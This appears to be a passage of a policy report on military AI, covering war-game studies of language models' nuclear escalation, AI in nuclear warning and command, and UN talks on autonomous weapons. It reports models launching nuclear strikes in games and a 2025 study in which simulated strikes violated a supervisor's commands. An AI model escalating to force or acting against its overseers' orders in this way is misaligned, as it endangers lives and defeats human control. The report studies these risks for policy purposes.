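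*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) described a board game in which only the model's side had nuclear weapons and launching them won immediately, with no possible retaliation. Five of the nine models launched in most runs under every condition. In English, when the model's side was already winning comfortably, GPT-5.2 launched every time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 53% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 40% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 never.

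| Study | Models | Size | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 | 120 games | 0 to 0.2% of actions |
| Rivera and colleagues | GPT-4-Base | 30 games | About 7% of actions |
| Payne | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash | 21 games | Up to 95% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | Eight, including GPT-5.2 | About 380,000 answers, including other nuclear topics | Under 2% of crisis answers |
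| Touchent | Nine, including GPT-5.2 | 30 runs per model, language and situation | 0 to 100% of runs |

Some of this variation arises because a small chance of nuclear use per choice adds up over a game. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two players made about 31 choices per game. If each choice had a 1.9% chance of being nuclear use, the highest rate that Jensen and colleagues found, and the choices were independent, about 45% of games would include at least one nuclear strike. The rest of the variation probably comes from the rules and the wording, since GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in each of the three 2026 studies.

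A 2025 study tested 12 models, including Claude 3.5 and OpenAI's o1. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), the simulations included nuclear strikes that violated a supervisor's commands, and stronger reasoning did not prevent this. Developers have since released successors to the models in this study and in the 2024 and 2026 experiments.

### Why models might escalate

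One proposed cause of escalation by AI models is the text they learn from. Rivera and colleagues suggest that international relations scholars write more about how nations escalate than about how they de-escalate, so a model trained on their work may learn the same emphasis. Payne adds that much Cold War strategic writing treats tactical nuclear weapons as usable. Neither study tested this explanation.

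Touchent found some indirect support for it. Given an English prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and in 37% when told to reason in Japanese. The Japanese reasoning often mentioned moral costs and millions of lives, although the prompt contained no moral language. Touchent suspects that this reflects how Japanese texts discuss nuclear weapons. But adding the instruction to reason in English had itself raised the launch rate from 40% to 93%, so small changes in wording can have a large effect even when the language stays the same.

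Framing also had a large effect in the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues. Models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea, but in about 10% when they advised the United States in otherwise identical situations. Part of this difference reflects states' different nuclear doctrines. When the researchers read a sample of the answers, a quarter of those written for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. Extra sentences about a threat to the nation's survival and the option of a nuclear strike had a smaller effect, adding at most eight percentage points.

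In Payne's games, deadlines seemed to matter most. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models, usually because it held back while its opponents escalated. In games with a deadline, it escalated sharply and won six out of eight. But the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, including one about an imminent nuclear attack and another about the destruction of the player's government, so the scenarios may explain part of the effect.

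Payne also proposes that models, which have no family to lose, lack fear. Kennedy and Khrushchev were frightened during the Cuban missile crisis, and the taboo against nuclear weapons may rest partly on horror at images of Hiroshima. This explanation fits research cited by Lamparth and colleagues on early American attempts to replace human players with computer models, which produced more "rational" play but also more nuclear use. Still, people might also use more nuclear weapons in a game that rewarded their use and in which nobody died.

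The clearest evidence about causes comes from comparing GPT-4 with GPT-4-Base, a version of the same model without safety training. About 7% of GPT-4-Base's actions were nuclear strikes, while GPT-4 made none in the neutral games. Training can therefore make a large difference. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-4-Base was also worse at following instructions and received less information about past turns.

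Speed can also cause escalation, depending on how two systems interact. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, explains that a deterrent threat works only if the rival is reassured that it will escape punishment by holding back. If software can retaliate before anyone can stop it, or if the rival suspects this, holding back no longer looks safe. Suppose two defence systems each answer an attack within five seconds, and each answer is one step more violent than the last. They would escalate six steps in half a minute, before either government had assembled its advisers. The language-model games hardly test this, because each turn begins only after both sides have moved in the previous one.

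### Crewless weapons and the threshold for force

Games with human players offer better evidence about speed. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, published in 2020 by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, describes a game in which people commanded forces with many autonomous systems in a confrontation in East Asia. The speed of those systems led to inadvertent escalation. The game was exploratory, so it shows how this could happen but not how often.

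In war games by the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg, national security professionals responded less forcefully when an opponent shot down a drone than when it shot down an aircraft with a crew. Something similar seems to have happened in June 2019, when President Donald Trump called off a retaliatory strike after Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. He said the expected 150 deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

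The two results are compatible, because RAND's game was about how fast weapons react and Lin-Greenberg's were about what governments do after losing a drone. When a drone is lost, there is no pilot's death to retaliate for and no prisoner to rescue, so leaders can wait before responding. But if the drone's escort is programmed to return fire, the fighting may have spread before leaders decide what to do.

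Because drones carry no crew, shooting one down provokes a milder response, but governments may also be more willing to use force. A leader who would not risk a pilot over a disputed coast may send a drone, and the other side may shoot at it more readily because it expects little retaliation. Suppose a country flies ten crewed missions a year, its rival shoots down 10% of them, and each loss has a 50% chance of starting a wider fight. On average, there would be one fight every two years. With drones, the country might fly 50 missions a year and lose 20% of them, with only a 5% chance of a fight each time, and the average would be the same. These numbers are invented, but they show why Lin-Greenberg's finding does not prove that drones make war less likely overall. The overall risk also depends on how many more missions governments fly and how many more drones their rivals shoot down.

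Each side may also misjudge how much the other values a machine. A military can easily accept losing a cheap quadcopter, but it may value a crewless submarine that tracks nuclear missiles more than it values a fighter pilot.

### How far a game resembles a crisis

The models' high rates of nuclear use partly reflect instructions that favoured it. Touchent told the model that its leaders expected it to win, and launching was always the winning move. Payne told the models in one scenario that the side that struck first would probably survive, and in another that "all options must be considered". Escalation also usually gained territory in Payne's games, which makes it less surprising that no model made a concession. These experiments test whether a model stays restrained under pressure to escalate, which matters because a real leader may also demand victory. However, the results do not predict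 how often a model would recommend a strike in an ordinary briefing.

The games also leave out much of what restrains governments. No parliament can refuse funding, no officer can question an order, and allies are mentioned in the briefing but cannot object. In the game by Rivera and colleagues, actions take effect immediately, whereas moving a real army takes weeks, which gives diplomats time to talk. Domestic politics can also encourage escalation, since voters may punish a leader who looks weak.

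Fixed menus of answers are another limitation. Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of their questions with "None of the above" added. Models chose it in 19% of the crisis answers and in 14 of 24 answers about arms control, where they always proposed conditional cooperation. Most of the alternatives were close to a listed option, but the original menu had left out some of the compromises. In Touchent's study, several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear strikes, so he presented the decision as a move in an academic game. His launch rates therefore describe how the models behave under that framing.

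Human war games share some of these faults, because the experts in Lamparth's teams also knew that nobody would die. But people draw on their careers, memories and loyalties when they play, while the tested models could not reproduce even the difference between a pacifist and a sociopath.

A model's choice in a game is not a state's choice. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. More likely, a hurried staff officer would ask a model for options and get a list that includes a nuclear threat. Jensen and colleagues worry that tools that suggest such threats so readily could help normalize them.

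### Testing for escalation before use

An armed force can test a model in crisis scenarios before giving it to staff, but a few trials are not enough to reliably reveal rare recommendations. If a model recommends a nuclear strike in 1% of its answers, five trials have only about a 5% chance of revealing it. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once takes about 300 trials. At the 0.2% rate of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, it takes about 1,500 trials.

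Jensen and colleagues recommend asking each question repeatedly, shuffling the order of the answers, changing which state the model advises and testing different subjects separately. Subjects need separate tests because a model can be cautious in a crisis and uncooperative elsewhere. For example, Claude was among the least forceful models in the crisis scenarios but rejected arms control agreements more often than most. The other 2026 studies suggest that tests should also include deadlines and foreign languages. Testers should also examine the finished product, since its instructions, documents and tools may change the model's behaviour. They should repeat the tests after each update.

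Such tests can reveal that a model is dangerous but cannot certify that it is safe. Nobody has set an acceptable rate of nuclear threats, and Jensen and colleagues have no expert answers to compare with the models'. Gemini gave the most consistent crisis answers in their benchmark but also chose nuclear use most often, so consistency is not a good substitute for a standard.

### Prompts and settings that restrain

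*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) argues that calls to restrict these models are premature because users can reduce escalation with simple changes. Elbaum and Panter repeated Rivera and colleagues' neutral game with a small model, Mistral-7B, changing either its prompt or its temperature, and ran ten games for each version.

Temperature controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words. At a temperature of 1, a model picks each word at random according to the probabilities it has calculated. Lower temperatures favour the most likely words. If "wait" has a probability of 60% and "attack" 40%, lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes these probabilities to about 69% and 31%. Near zero, the model almost always picks "wait".

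| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Added summary of research on escalation | Not stated | 8% |
| Prompt to balance aims against risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Prompt to consider de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

The de-escalation prompt also eliminated nuclear attacks, whereas the unmodified model made about six attacks in ten games. Even with the prompt, the score rose over the two weeks, ending at 6.5, compared with 11.1 without it.

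These are large reductions for almost no effort, and armed forces that use such models should probably make these changes. But the results do not justify the broader conclusion about restrictions. Elbaum and Panter tested one small model with little safety training. They regard it as a hard case, but a larger model may respond differently. If "attack" were the more likely word, a lower temperature would make the model choose it nearly every time. A commander who wants bolder options can also easily delete the prompt.

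Restraint may also put a country at a disadvantage. In Payne's open-ended games, opponents learned that GPT-5.2 would not escalate and took advantage of it. The rules favoured aggression, so this might not happen in a real crisis, but a government would reasonably ask whether a cautious model would lead it to give up too much. Elbaum and Panter did not measure whether the nations achieved their aims, so their results cannot answer this question.

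### Advisers and pauses

When models only advise, a person still makes the decision, but Rivera and colleagues warn that leaders may act on the advice with little thought. The experiments on automation bias described earlier support that concern, especially when people have little time. The advice can also vary between runs. DeepSeek's model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers to 42% of the crisis questions, so an official who asked once could get a nuclear threat and never learn that the next run would have advised talks.

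Staff could run each question many times and show the official how often each answer came up. They could also require at least one concession in every list of options, since the models in Payne's study never chose one unprompted. No study of crisis advice has tested whether these steps improve decisions.

None of these experiments tested deliberate pauses either. The case for pauses rests on RAND's game, Lonergan's argument about reassurance and, more weakly, Payne's results with deadlines. GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in one of six open-ended games and in all eight with a deadline. A pause would give officials time to ask whether an attack was an accident. Payne's players could not tell this from the other side's move.

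A side that pauses may lose forces to one that does not, and a ship cannot wait while a missile approaches. A rule requiring pauses would therefore have to exempt immediate self-defence and apply to steps that widen a conflict, such as striking a new country or using a new class of weapon. States could write such pauses into agreements on military incidents, but a government can also adopt them alone where waiting carries little risk. This is often true after the loss of a drone, because there is no crew to rescue.

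## AI in nuclear warning and command

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures and systems that detect an attack, decide on nuclear use and pass on orders. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025) notes that automation has been part of it for decades. Newer AI could process more sensor data in less time, but the consequences of a mistake are far worse here than anywhere else in military AI. In *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) define a global catastrophe as at least a million deaths across several regions. They doubt that autonomous weapons will cause one in the near term, but they see a much higher risk of one from combining AI with nuclear weapons.

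### From detection to launch

Satellites first detect the heat of a missile's exhaust, and ground radars track the missile once it rises above their horizon. Officers at a warning centre then assess whether the sensors are working and whether the signals mean an attack. Commanders advise the political leader on what is coming and how to respond, and the leader decides. Finally, the headquarters transmits a coded order to the crews of missiles, submarines and bombers, who check that it is genuine.

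AI could contribute at every step of nuclear warning and command. It could distinguish a missile's exhaust from a forest fire, combine satellite and radar data, predict where the warheads will land, rank the possible responses and route messages around damaged links. According to the Future of Life Institute (2023), agencies considering such uses intend them to reduce human error.

Outsiders know little about which of these uses exist. SIPRI (2026) surveyed China, India and the United States, and relied heavily on technical journals, news and industry reports because official policy is unclear. It found that AI improves China's surveillance, communications and command functions. But the same satellite may be used to detect both nuclear and conventional missiles, so this finding doesn't show how much a Chinese nuclear warning would depend on AI. India has told the UN that humans would take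 any decision to use nuclear weapons and that AI might improve the systems around that decision. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision, which permits considerable use of AI as long as a person is involved.

Russia inherited a Soviet system known as Perimeter, or the "dead hand", which could pass on a launch order if an attack killed the leadership. Russia has also tested Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone that the US delegation complained about at the UN in 2025. A drone that crosses an ocean out of radio contact would need considerable autonomy, though not necessarily machine learning. The least public evidence is available for Israel, North Korea and Pakistan.

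### The minutes between warning and impact

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one launched from a submarine near the coast may take only 10 to 15. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that a president would have six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar screen. In a 2016 election debate, Hillary Clinton said about four minutes would pass between a president's order and the launch. Governments keep most of the rest of the timeline secret, so the table uses assumed figures where none are public.

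| Step | Land-based missile (minutes) | Submarine missile (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Detection and assessment | 10 | 4 |
| Reaching and briefing the leader | 4 | 2 |
| Decision | 10 | 2 |
| Transmission and launch | 4 | 4 |
| Margin before impact | 2 | 0 |
| Total flight time | 30 | 12 |

The best argument for AI in nuclear warning, and a good one, is that it could give a leader more time to decide. If software cut the time needed to detect and assess a land-based missile from ten minutes to five, the leader could have 15 minutes to decide instead of ten. That would be enough to question the warning officers or telephone the other capital.

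Planners might instead use the five minutes to prepare a longer list of strike options, or to run the warning system with fewer staff. A rival that learned of the improvement could also move its submarines closer, which would shorten the warning time again. The European Leadership Network's *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (2025) describes many of the benefits and risks as closely interconnected, and speed is a clear example.

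Faster warning may also tempt a state to adopt launch on warning, a more dangerous policy under which it fires its missiles before the incoming ones land. A state whose warning is too slow for this has to plan to absorb the attack and retaliate afterwards, when it at least knows that the attack was real. The US Defense Department has reported that China is building the satellites and radars it would need for launch on warning. If AI makes the policy practical for a state with slower warning, its leaders will decide whether to retaliate after an alarm, before any explosion has confirmed the attack.

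Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, fears that the faster tempo could make leaders feel compelled to authorise responses before they understand the situation. Garcia, a member of GC REAIM, also expects AI to make false alarms more likely. That is less certain, because a better classifier could reduce them. The effect depends on how the classifier handles events missing from its training data, such as the one that caused the most famous false alarm.

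### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded the night shift at a Soviet warning centre south of Moscow. The computer signalled that the United States had launched a missile, then four more. Soviet-American relations were at a low point, since a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard less than four weeks earlier. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile exhaust.

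Petrov gave several reasons in later interviews. He thought a real American attack would involve hundreds of missiles instead of five, he knew the satellite system was new and had faults, and the ground radars had detected nothing. He also admitted that he had been far from certain.

His first reason can be expressed statistically. In an example with invented figures, a warning system never misses an attack but raises a false alarm on one night in 1,000. On a quiet night, when the chance of an attack is 1 in 100,000, an alarm has only about a 1% chance of being real. In a severe crisis, when the chance of an attack has risen to 1 in 100, the same alarm has a 91% chance of being real. But if only one real attack in 100 would start with as few missiles as the alarm shows, while nearly all false alarms show that few, the chance that the crisis alarm is real falls from 91% to about 9%.

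A programmer could write that reasoning into software, so a machine might also have got the answer right. But an enemy who discovered the rule could begin with a small salvo aimed at the leadership, and the software would treat it as a false alarm. Petrov's second reason is harder to automate. He doubted the machine because of what he knew about how its makers had built it, and that knowledge was not in its data. Nobody has ever launched a nuclear missile attack, so developers would have to train a machine-learning system on test flights and simulations. Its confidence in a real crisis would partly reflect how well the simulations matched a real attack.

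It is also unclear how much depended on Petrov. He had no authority to launch anything, and Russia's mission to the UN said in 2006 that no decision on nuclear use could rest on a single source of data. On that account, the lack of a radar signal would have prevented a launch even if he had passed the alarm on as genuine. But his superiors would have had an apparently confirmed warning and a few minutes to wait for the radars, and nobody knows what they would have done.

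A false alarm in the United States in November 1979 is clearer evidence for the value of independent sensors. Data from a training exercise appeared on live screens as a large Soviet attack, and officers rejected it after they checked the satellites and radars directly. AI could unintentionally weaken this protection. If one model interprets both the satellite and radar data, errors in the two interpretations become correlated, as errors do when many headquarters share Maven. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports a related worry among experts, including former military officials, that false or corrupted data could "poison" a nuclear decision system.

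Petrov had an advantage over the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado because he did not believe that a missile would hit him within a minute. He also distrusted his equipment. The experiments on trust in machines suggest that an officer who had watched a better system work perfectly for ten years might trust it.

### Hiding the weapons that would retaliate

Leaders feel less pressure to act on a warning if their state has second-strike capability, meaning that enough of its nuclear weapons would survive an attack for it to retaliate with devastating force. States usually obtain this capability by hiding weapons in submarines and on missile trucks that move along roads and through forests. An enemy that can't find these weapons has little to gain from striking first.

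In 2017 the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that better sensors and computing were already eroding the protection that nuclear forces get from being hard to find. AI could extend the trend. Satellites and drones produce more images than people can examine, the problem that led the Pentagon to start Project Maven. A program that can recognize a missile launcher can search millions of these images for one.

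An attacker that finds a mobile launcher must still hit it after it has moved. Suppose the launcher travels at 40 km/h, analysts take 15 minutes to recognise it in an image, and the attacking missile takes another 30 minutes to arrive. The launcher could by then be anywhere within 30 kilometres of where it was seen. If a warhead destroys launchers within three kilometres, the attacker needs at least 100 warheads to cover that circle. Software that cuts the recognition time to one minute reduces the radius to about 21 kilometres and the number of warheads to about 47, which is still far too many to use on one launcher. The attack becomes more feasible if roads confine the launcher to a few routes, or if the attacker can watch it continuously and correct the missile's course in flight. Continuous tracking and course correction would require better satellites, data links and missiles as well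 as better recognition software.

The attacker also has to find almost every launcher. If a state has 50 launchers and an enemy has a 95% chance of destroying each one independently, the chance of destroying them all is under 8%. Even at 99% per launcher, there is a 40% chance that at least one survives, and a single launcher may carry several warheads.

Submarines are even harder to find. At long range, the sound of a quiet submarine is fainter than the noise from waves, ships and animals. Software can combine many weak signals, and averaging the readings of 100 sensors with independent noise cuts that noise tenfold. But the sensors have to be close enough to receive some of the signal, which is difficult to arrange across an ocean.

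The nuclear policy researchers Steve Fetter and Jaganath Sankaran reply to the pessimists that hiding and countermeasures can keep pace with such technologies. A state can build decoys, jam radar satellites, move launchers when no satellite is overhead, or keep submarines in waters its own navy guards. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who similarly thinks countermeasures could defeat such efforts even if the attacker had an AI far more intelligent than people. It also cites others who expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived.

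Newer AI helps both the armies that hide missile launchers and those that search for them. The hiding side can use AI to test its camouflage, plan irregular patrol routes and imitate the radio traffic of a missile unit that isn't there. Physical limits favour this side, since no analysis can recover a signal that never reached a sensor. The searching side may gain more if AI speeds up research into new sensors or helps it break into the networks that record where the launchers are.

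The reply is more persuasive for Russia, which has a huge territory and many launchers and submarines, than for North Korea. North Korea has a small road network and an opponent with far better satellites, so a modest improvement in tracking could matter much more there.

### Why a false belief can be enough

A government has to guess what its rival can do to judge whether its own weapons are safe, and AI makes the guess harder. Inspectors can count missiles and bombers, but Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count and that people often misjudge its capabilities. They add that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis.

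A government that fears losing its nuclear weapons to an attack can move launchers out of their bases, give local commanders authority to fire, or adopt launch on warning. Each step protects its ability to retaliate but makes an accidental war more likely. Suppose a serious false alarm occurs once every ten years. If leaders who trust their submarines to survive wait every time, false alarms never start a war. If leaders who think their weapons are vulnerable fire in response to one alarm in 20, false alarms start a war about once every 200 years. The difference comes entirely from what the leaders believe, so it would be the same even if the rival's tracking system did not work.

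A state may struggle to reassure its rivals that it can't find their submarines. To prove this, it would have to reveal what its sensors can detect, which would help the submarines hide. The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI are keeping secret create a similar problem, because other nuclear states have to guess whether their own command systems are affected.

The Soviet Union built Perimeter to protect its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Rendall and colleagues treat it as a precedent for automating launch decisions and think that automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. By most public accounts, though, Perimeter's designers left the last step to a small crew in a bunker. The system may also have made leaders more patient, because they could wait out a doubtful warning knowing that retaliation would follow if the attack was real. But a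 rival has to know about such a system to be deterred by it, and the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret.

### Pledges of human control

On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Peru, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement has no means of enforcement, but it was the two governments' first joint commitment on this issue. Neither gave up any military advantage by making it, since neither appears to want a machine to start a nuclear war.

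Mexico then took the subject to the United Nations. The General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, adopted on 1 December 2025 as resolution 80/23, goes further than the statement by Biden and Xi. It demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems as a whole, including those that use AI. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies confirming that such systems will not autonomously initiate decisions on nuclear use. The resolution does not bind states.

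The UN General Assembly vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against the resolution, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). China, India and Pakistan abstained (Mennesson and Harjani, *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, 2026), so no nuclear-armed state supported it.

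The three Western opponents, France, the United Kingdom and the United States, objected in their *Explanation of vote* (2025) that the text did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI, and they repeated their own commitment to human control. The objection seems weak by itself, because the resolution does mention benefits, though only for disarmament, and Australia voted for it despite a similar complaint about balance. The breadth of the demand may have mattered more. A government that expects AI to improve its warning systems might not want to promise oversight of the whole command system in terms that other states could interpret, although the three did not give this reason.

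Russia's objections, in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), were more fundamental. Its delegate said that the subject belonged in wider talks on strategic stability, mainly among states with nuclear weapons, which would exclude most of the countries that a nuclear war would harm. He also called the initiative premature because states do not agree on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" means. This objection has some force, and Switzerland partly shared it even though it voted for the resolution. In UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), it said that the text did not deal with the specifics of ensuring human control over nuclear weapons. India abstained because it also considered the concepts unsettled, saw possible benefits in the technology and did not want to stigmatise all of it. Egypt regretted that Mexico had given up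 much of the text's original ambition in order to win over nuclear-weapon states, which still did not support it.

The resolution put the subject on the agenda of the Assembly's next session, which opened in September 2026. States without nuclear weapons have continued to press the issue outside the Assembly. In early December 2026, 75 parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep those weapons under human control, according to Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026). The nuclear powers did not attend the conference where the parties made this call.

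GC REAIM wants states to make human control over nuclear use a legally binding commitment. A binding commitment would be harder for a new government to drop than a sentence in a summit statement, and it could include nuclear-armed states that have made no clear pledge. Its effect would depend on which steps it covered, and existing texts differ widely on this.

| Step | US-China statement | French, British and US pledge | UN resolution |
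|---|---|---|---|
| Detection and assessment | No | Yes, if "critical to informing" the decision | Yes |
| Advice | No | Yes, if "critical to informing" the decision | Yes |
| Decision | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Transmission and launch | No | Yes, if "critical to executing" it | Yes |

The narrowest wording, agreed by the United States and China, requires only that a human make the decision to use nuclear weapons. It would be satisfied if one model reported an attack with 97% confidence, a second recommended a response, and a frightened leader approved it in two minutes. The models that chose nuclear options in war games would have as much influence recommending a response as they would controlling the missiles. The Western pledge also covers warning and advice, but it requires only human "control and involvement", which an officer who watches the screen and rejects nothing might satisfy.

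### What verification would require

Human control over nuclear launch is hard to verify, as is a limit on drones that choose their own targets, because both depend on software. An update could add or remove an automatic launch function without visibly changing the bunker.

The last step, launch, is probably the easiest to verify. A state could build its launch equipment so that no signal can pass until two people turn switches by hand, and could show inspectors that no computer can operate those switches. But inspectors would have to examine the actual circuits more than once, in the places a nuclear state guards most closely, and would need some assurance that no second circuit existed elsewhere. Such access would reveal how to disable the system, so states are unlikely to grant it to a rival.

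Where software provides warning or advice, inspectors would need to know whether officers could realistically disagree with it. That depends on whether officers can see the raw satellite and radar data, how many minutes they have to decide, and how often they reject false alarms in exercises. A state could publish its rules on the first two without revealing much. It would probably keep the exercise results secret, since a rival could learn from them how to fool its officers.

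A state can take some useful measures without inspection. It can keep separate software for satellites and radars, insert unannounced false alarms into training, and require its warning centre to report how reliable a model has been on similar events. These measures are in its own interest, because it too would suffer in a war that began by mistake.

Rivals could also check one another's alarms. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to set up a joint centre in Moscow where their officers would share data on missile launches, but it never opened. If one country's system had shown five missiles and the other's had shown none, officers there would have had the independent evidence that Petrov had to wait for.

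## International talks and agreements on military AI

No treaty deals specifically with military AI. Diplomats in Geneva have been discussing one on autonomous weapons since 2014. For other military AI, including targeting software such as Maven and Lavender, governments have adopted only non-binding resolutions and declarations, such as the UN resolution on AI in nuclear command. In September 2026 the United States and China also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, but have published no rules for using it.

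### The autonomous weapons talks

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts or prohibits weapons such as booby traps and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so one can block a proposal that the other 127 support. In 2019 they accepted principles under which international law applies to autonomous weapons and people remain responsible for using them. A review conference in 2021 made no further progress. According to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*, Russia, the United States and others resisted binding limits, and the conference sent the subject back to a group of experts. Switzerland complained that some countries were abusing the consensus rule.

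The UN General Assembly can adopt resolutions by majority vote. In October 2026, its First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes every UN member, voted on a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons, and 163 states supported it. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, as Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reported. A year earlier, 164 states had supported a milder Assembly text, which asked the CCW parties to finish working out the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". Support therefore barely fell when the wording became stronger. But Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states, and the United States and Russia can still block a treaty in the CCW.

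The next CCW review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that it start negotiations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference chose "develop". Government experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) quotes the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as saying the path to a binding instrument is "still open". The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026.

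The choice of verb lets the experts meet their mandate with a list of recommendations. They will still have to discuss which weapons states should prohibit and which they should only regulate, and supporters of a treaty could use the resulting text to negotiate one elsewhere. In the 1990s, supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines wrote their own treaty outside the CCW. More than 160 states joined it, but the United States, Russia and China did not. In 2025, five European states that border Russia decided to leave it because they feared an invasion.

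### The case for a treaty

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. The ICRC bases its argument on what a weapon's user can foresee. A soldier who fires a rifle knows roughly where the bullet will go, but a commander who sends an autonomous drone to search ten kilometres of road for armoured vehicles over three hours does not know which vehicle it will hit, or when. If a school bus is passing the vehicle when the drone strikes, the attack may be disproportionate, but nobody could have judged that beforehand.

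Existing law requires human judgement but does not specify how long or how widely a weapon may search for targets on its own. Two governments can agree that humans must remain responsible and still disagree on whether a three-hour search is too long. A treaty could set limits on time, area and type of target, which soldiers and courts could apply more easily than a general principle.

Supporters also want to act before armies depend on these weapons. The CCW parties agreed to ban blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had used them widely. Laurent Gisel of the ICRC told the Geneva conference that progress in AI had made regulation more urgent. The drone that searched for its own target in Zaporizhzhia suggests that the time to act early is already running out.

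### The case for existing law and national policy

In 2021 the American delegation said it preferred a non-binding text, because this would help clarify what international law requires and promote standards of responsible behaviour. The argument has some merit, since the law already forbids indiscriminate attacks with any weapon and states can revise guidelines much faster than a treaty. National policy can then add detail, as in a Pentagon directive of 2012, revised in 2023, that required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This wording left commanders free to use more autonomy against missiles than against people.

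The American objection has since broadened. In October 2026 the United States said that the UN was not the right place to discuss "superintelligence in the military domain", according to PressAfrik. (President Donald Trump prefers to call all AI "super intelligence".) VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of it. Better drafting could have met some of the 2021 concerns, but it cannot satisfy a government that rejects international regulation in principle.

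Russia has argued in the Geneva talks that existing humanitarian law is sufficient, that states first need an agreed definition, and that autonomous weapons could make fewer errors than human operators. Israel has also stressed that autonomy could make attacks more precise. China supports a ban in principle, but its proposed definition covers only weapons that nobody can stop after launch and that also have other extreme features. Hardly any real weapon would meet that definition, so China could accept such a ban without giving up much.

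The best argument against a ban is that it might exclude a weapon that would harm fewer civilians than the alternative. But national policy is a fragile safeguard, since one government can undo what another built. Before the war with Iran, the US defence secretary had dismantled most of the units that worked to prevent civilian harm. However, a treaty on autonomous weapons would not have prevented the strike on the school in Minab or the attacks that began with a Lavender score, because people approved them.

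### Resolutions, summits and declarations on wider military AI

The General Assembly deals with these other uses in a separate series of resolutions. The first, which the Netherlands and South Korea introduced in 2024, encouraged states to share knowledge with developing countries and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, with a focus on subjects other than autonomous weapons. The United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain* lists the risks named in the resolution, including miscalculation, a lower threshold for conflict and the spread of AI to armed groups. The 2025 resolution arranged informal exchanges in Geneva to discuss the Secretary-General's report. The table shows the United Nations' recorded votes on both 2025 resolutions.

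| Resolution | Where states voted | For | Against | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI, 2024 | First Committee | 165 | 2 | North Korea, Russia |
| Military AI, 2025 | Full Assembly | 167 | 5 | Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| Autonomous weapons, 2025 | Full Assembly | 164 | 6 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| Autonomous weapons, 2026 | First Committee | 163 | 5 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

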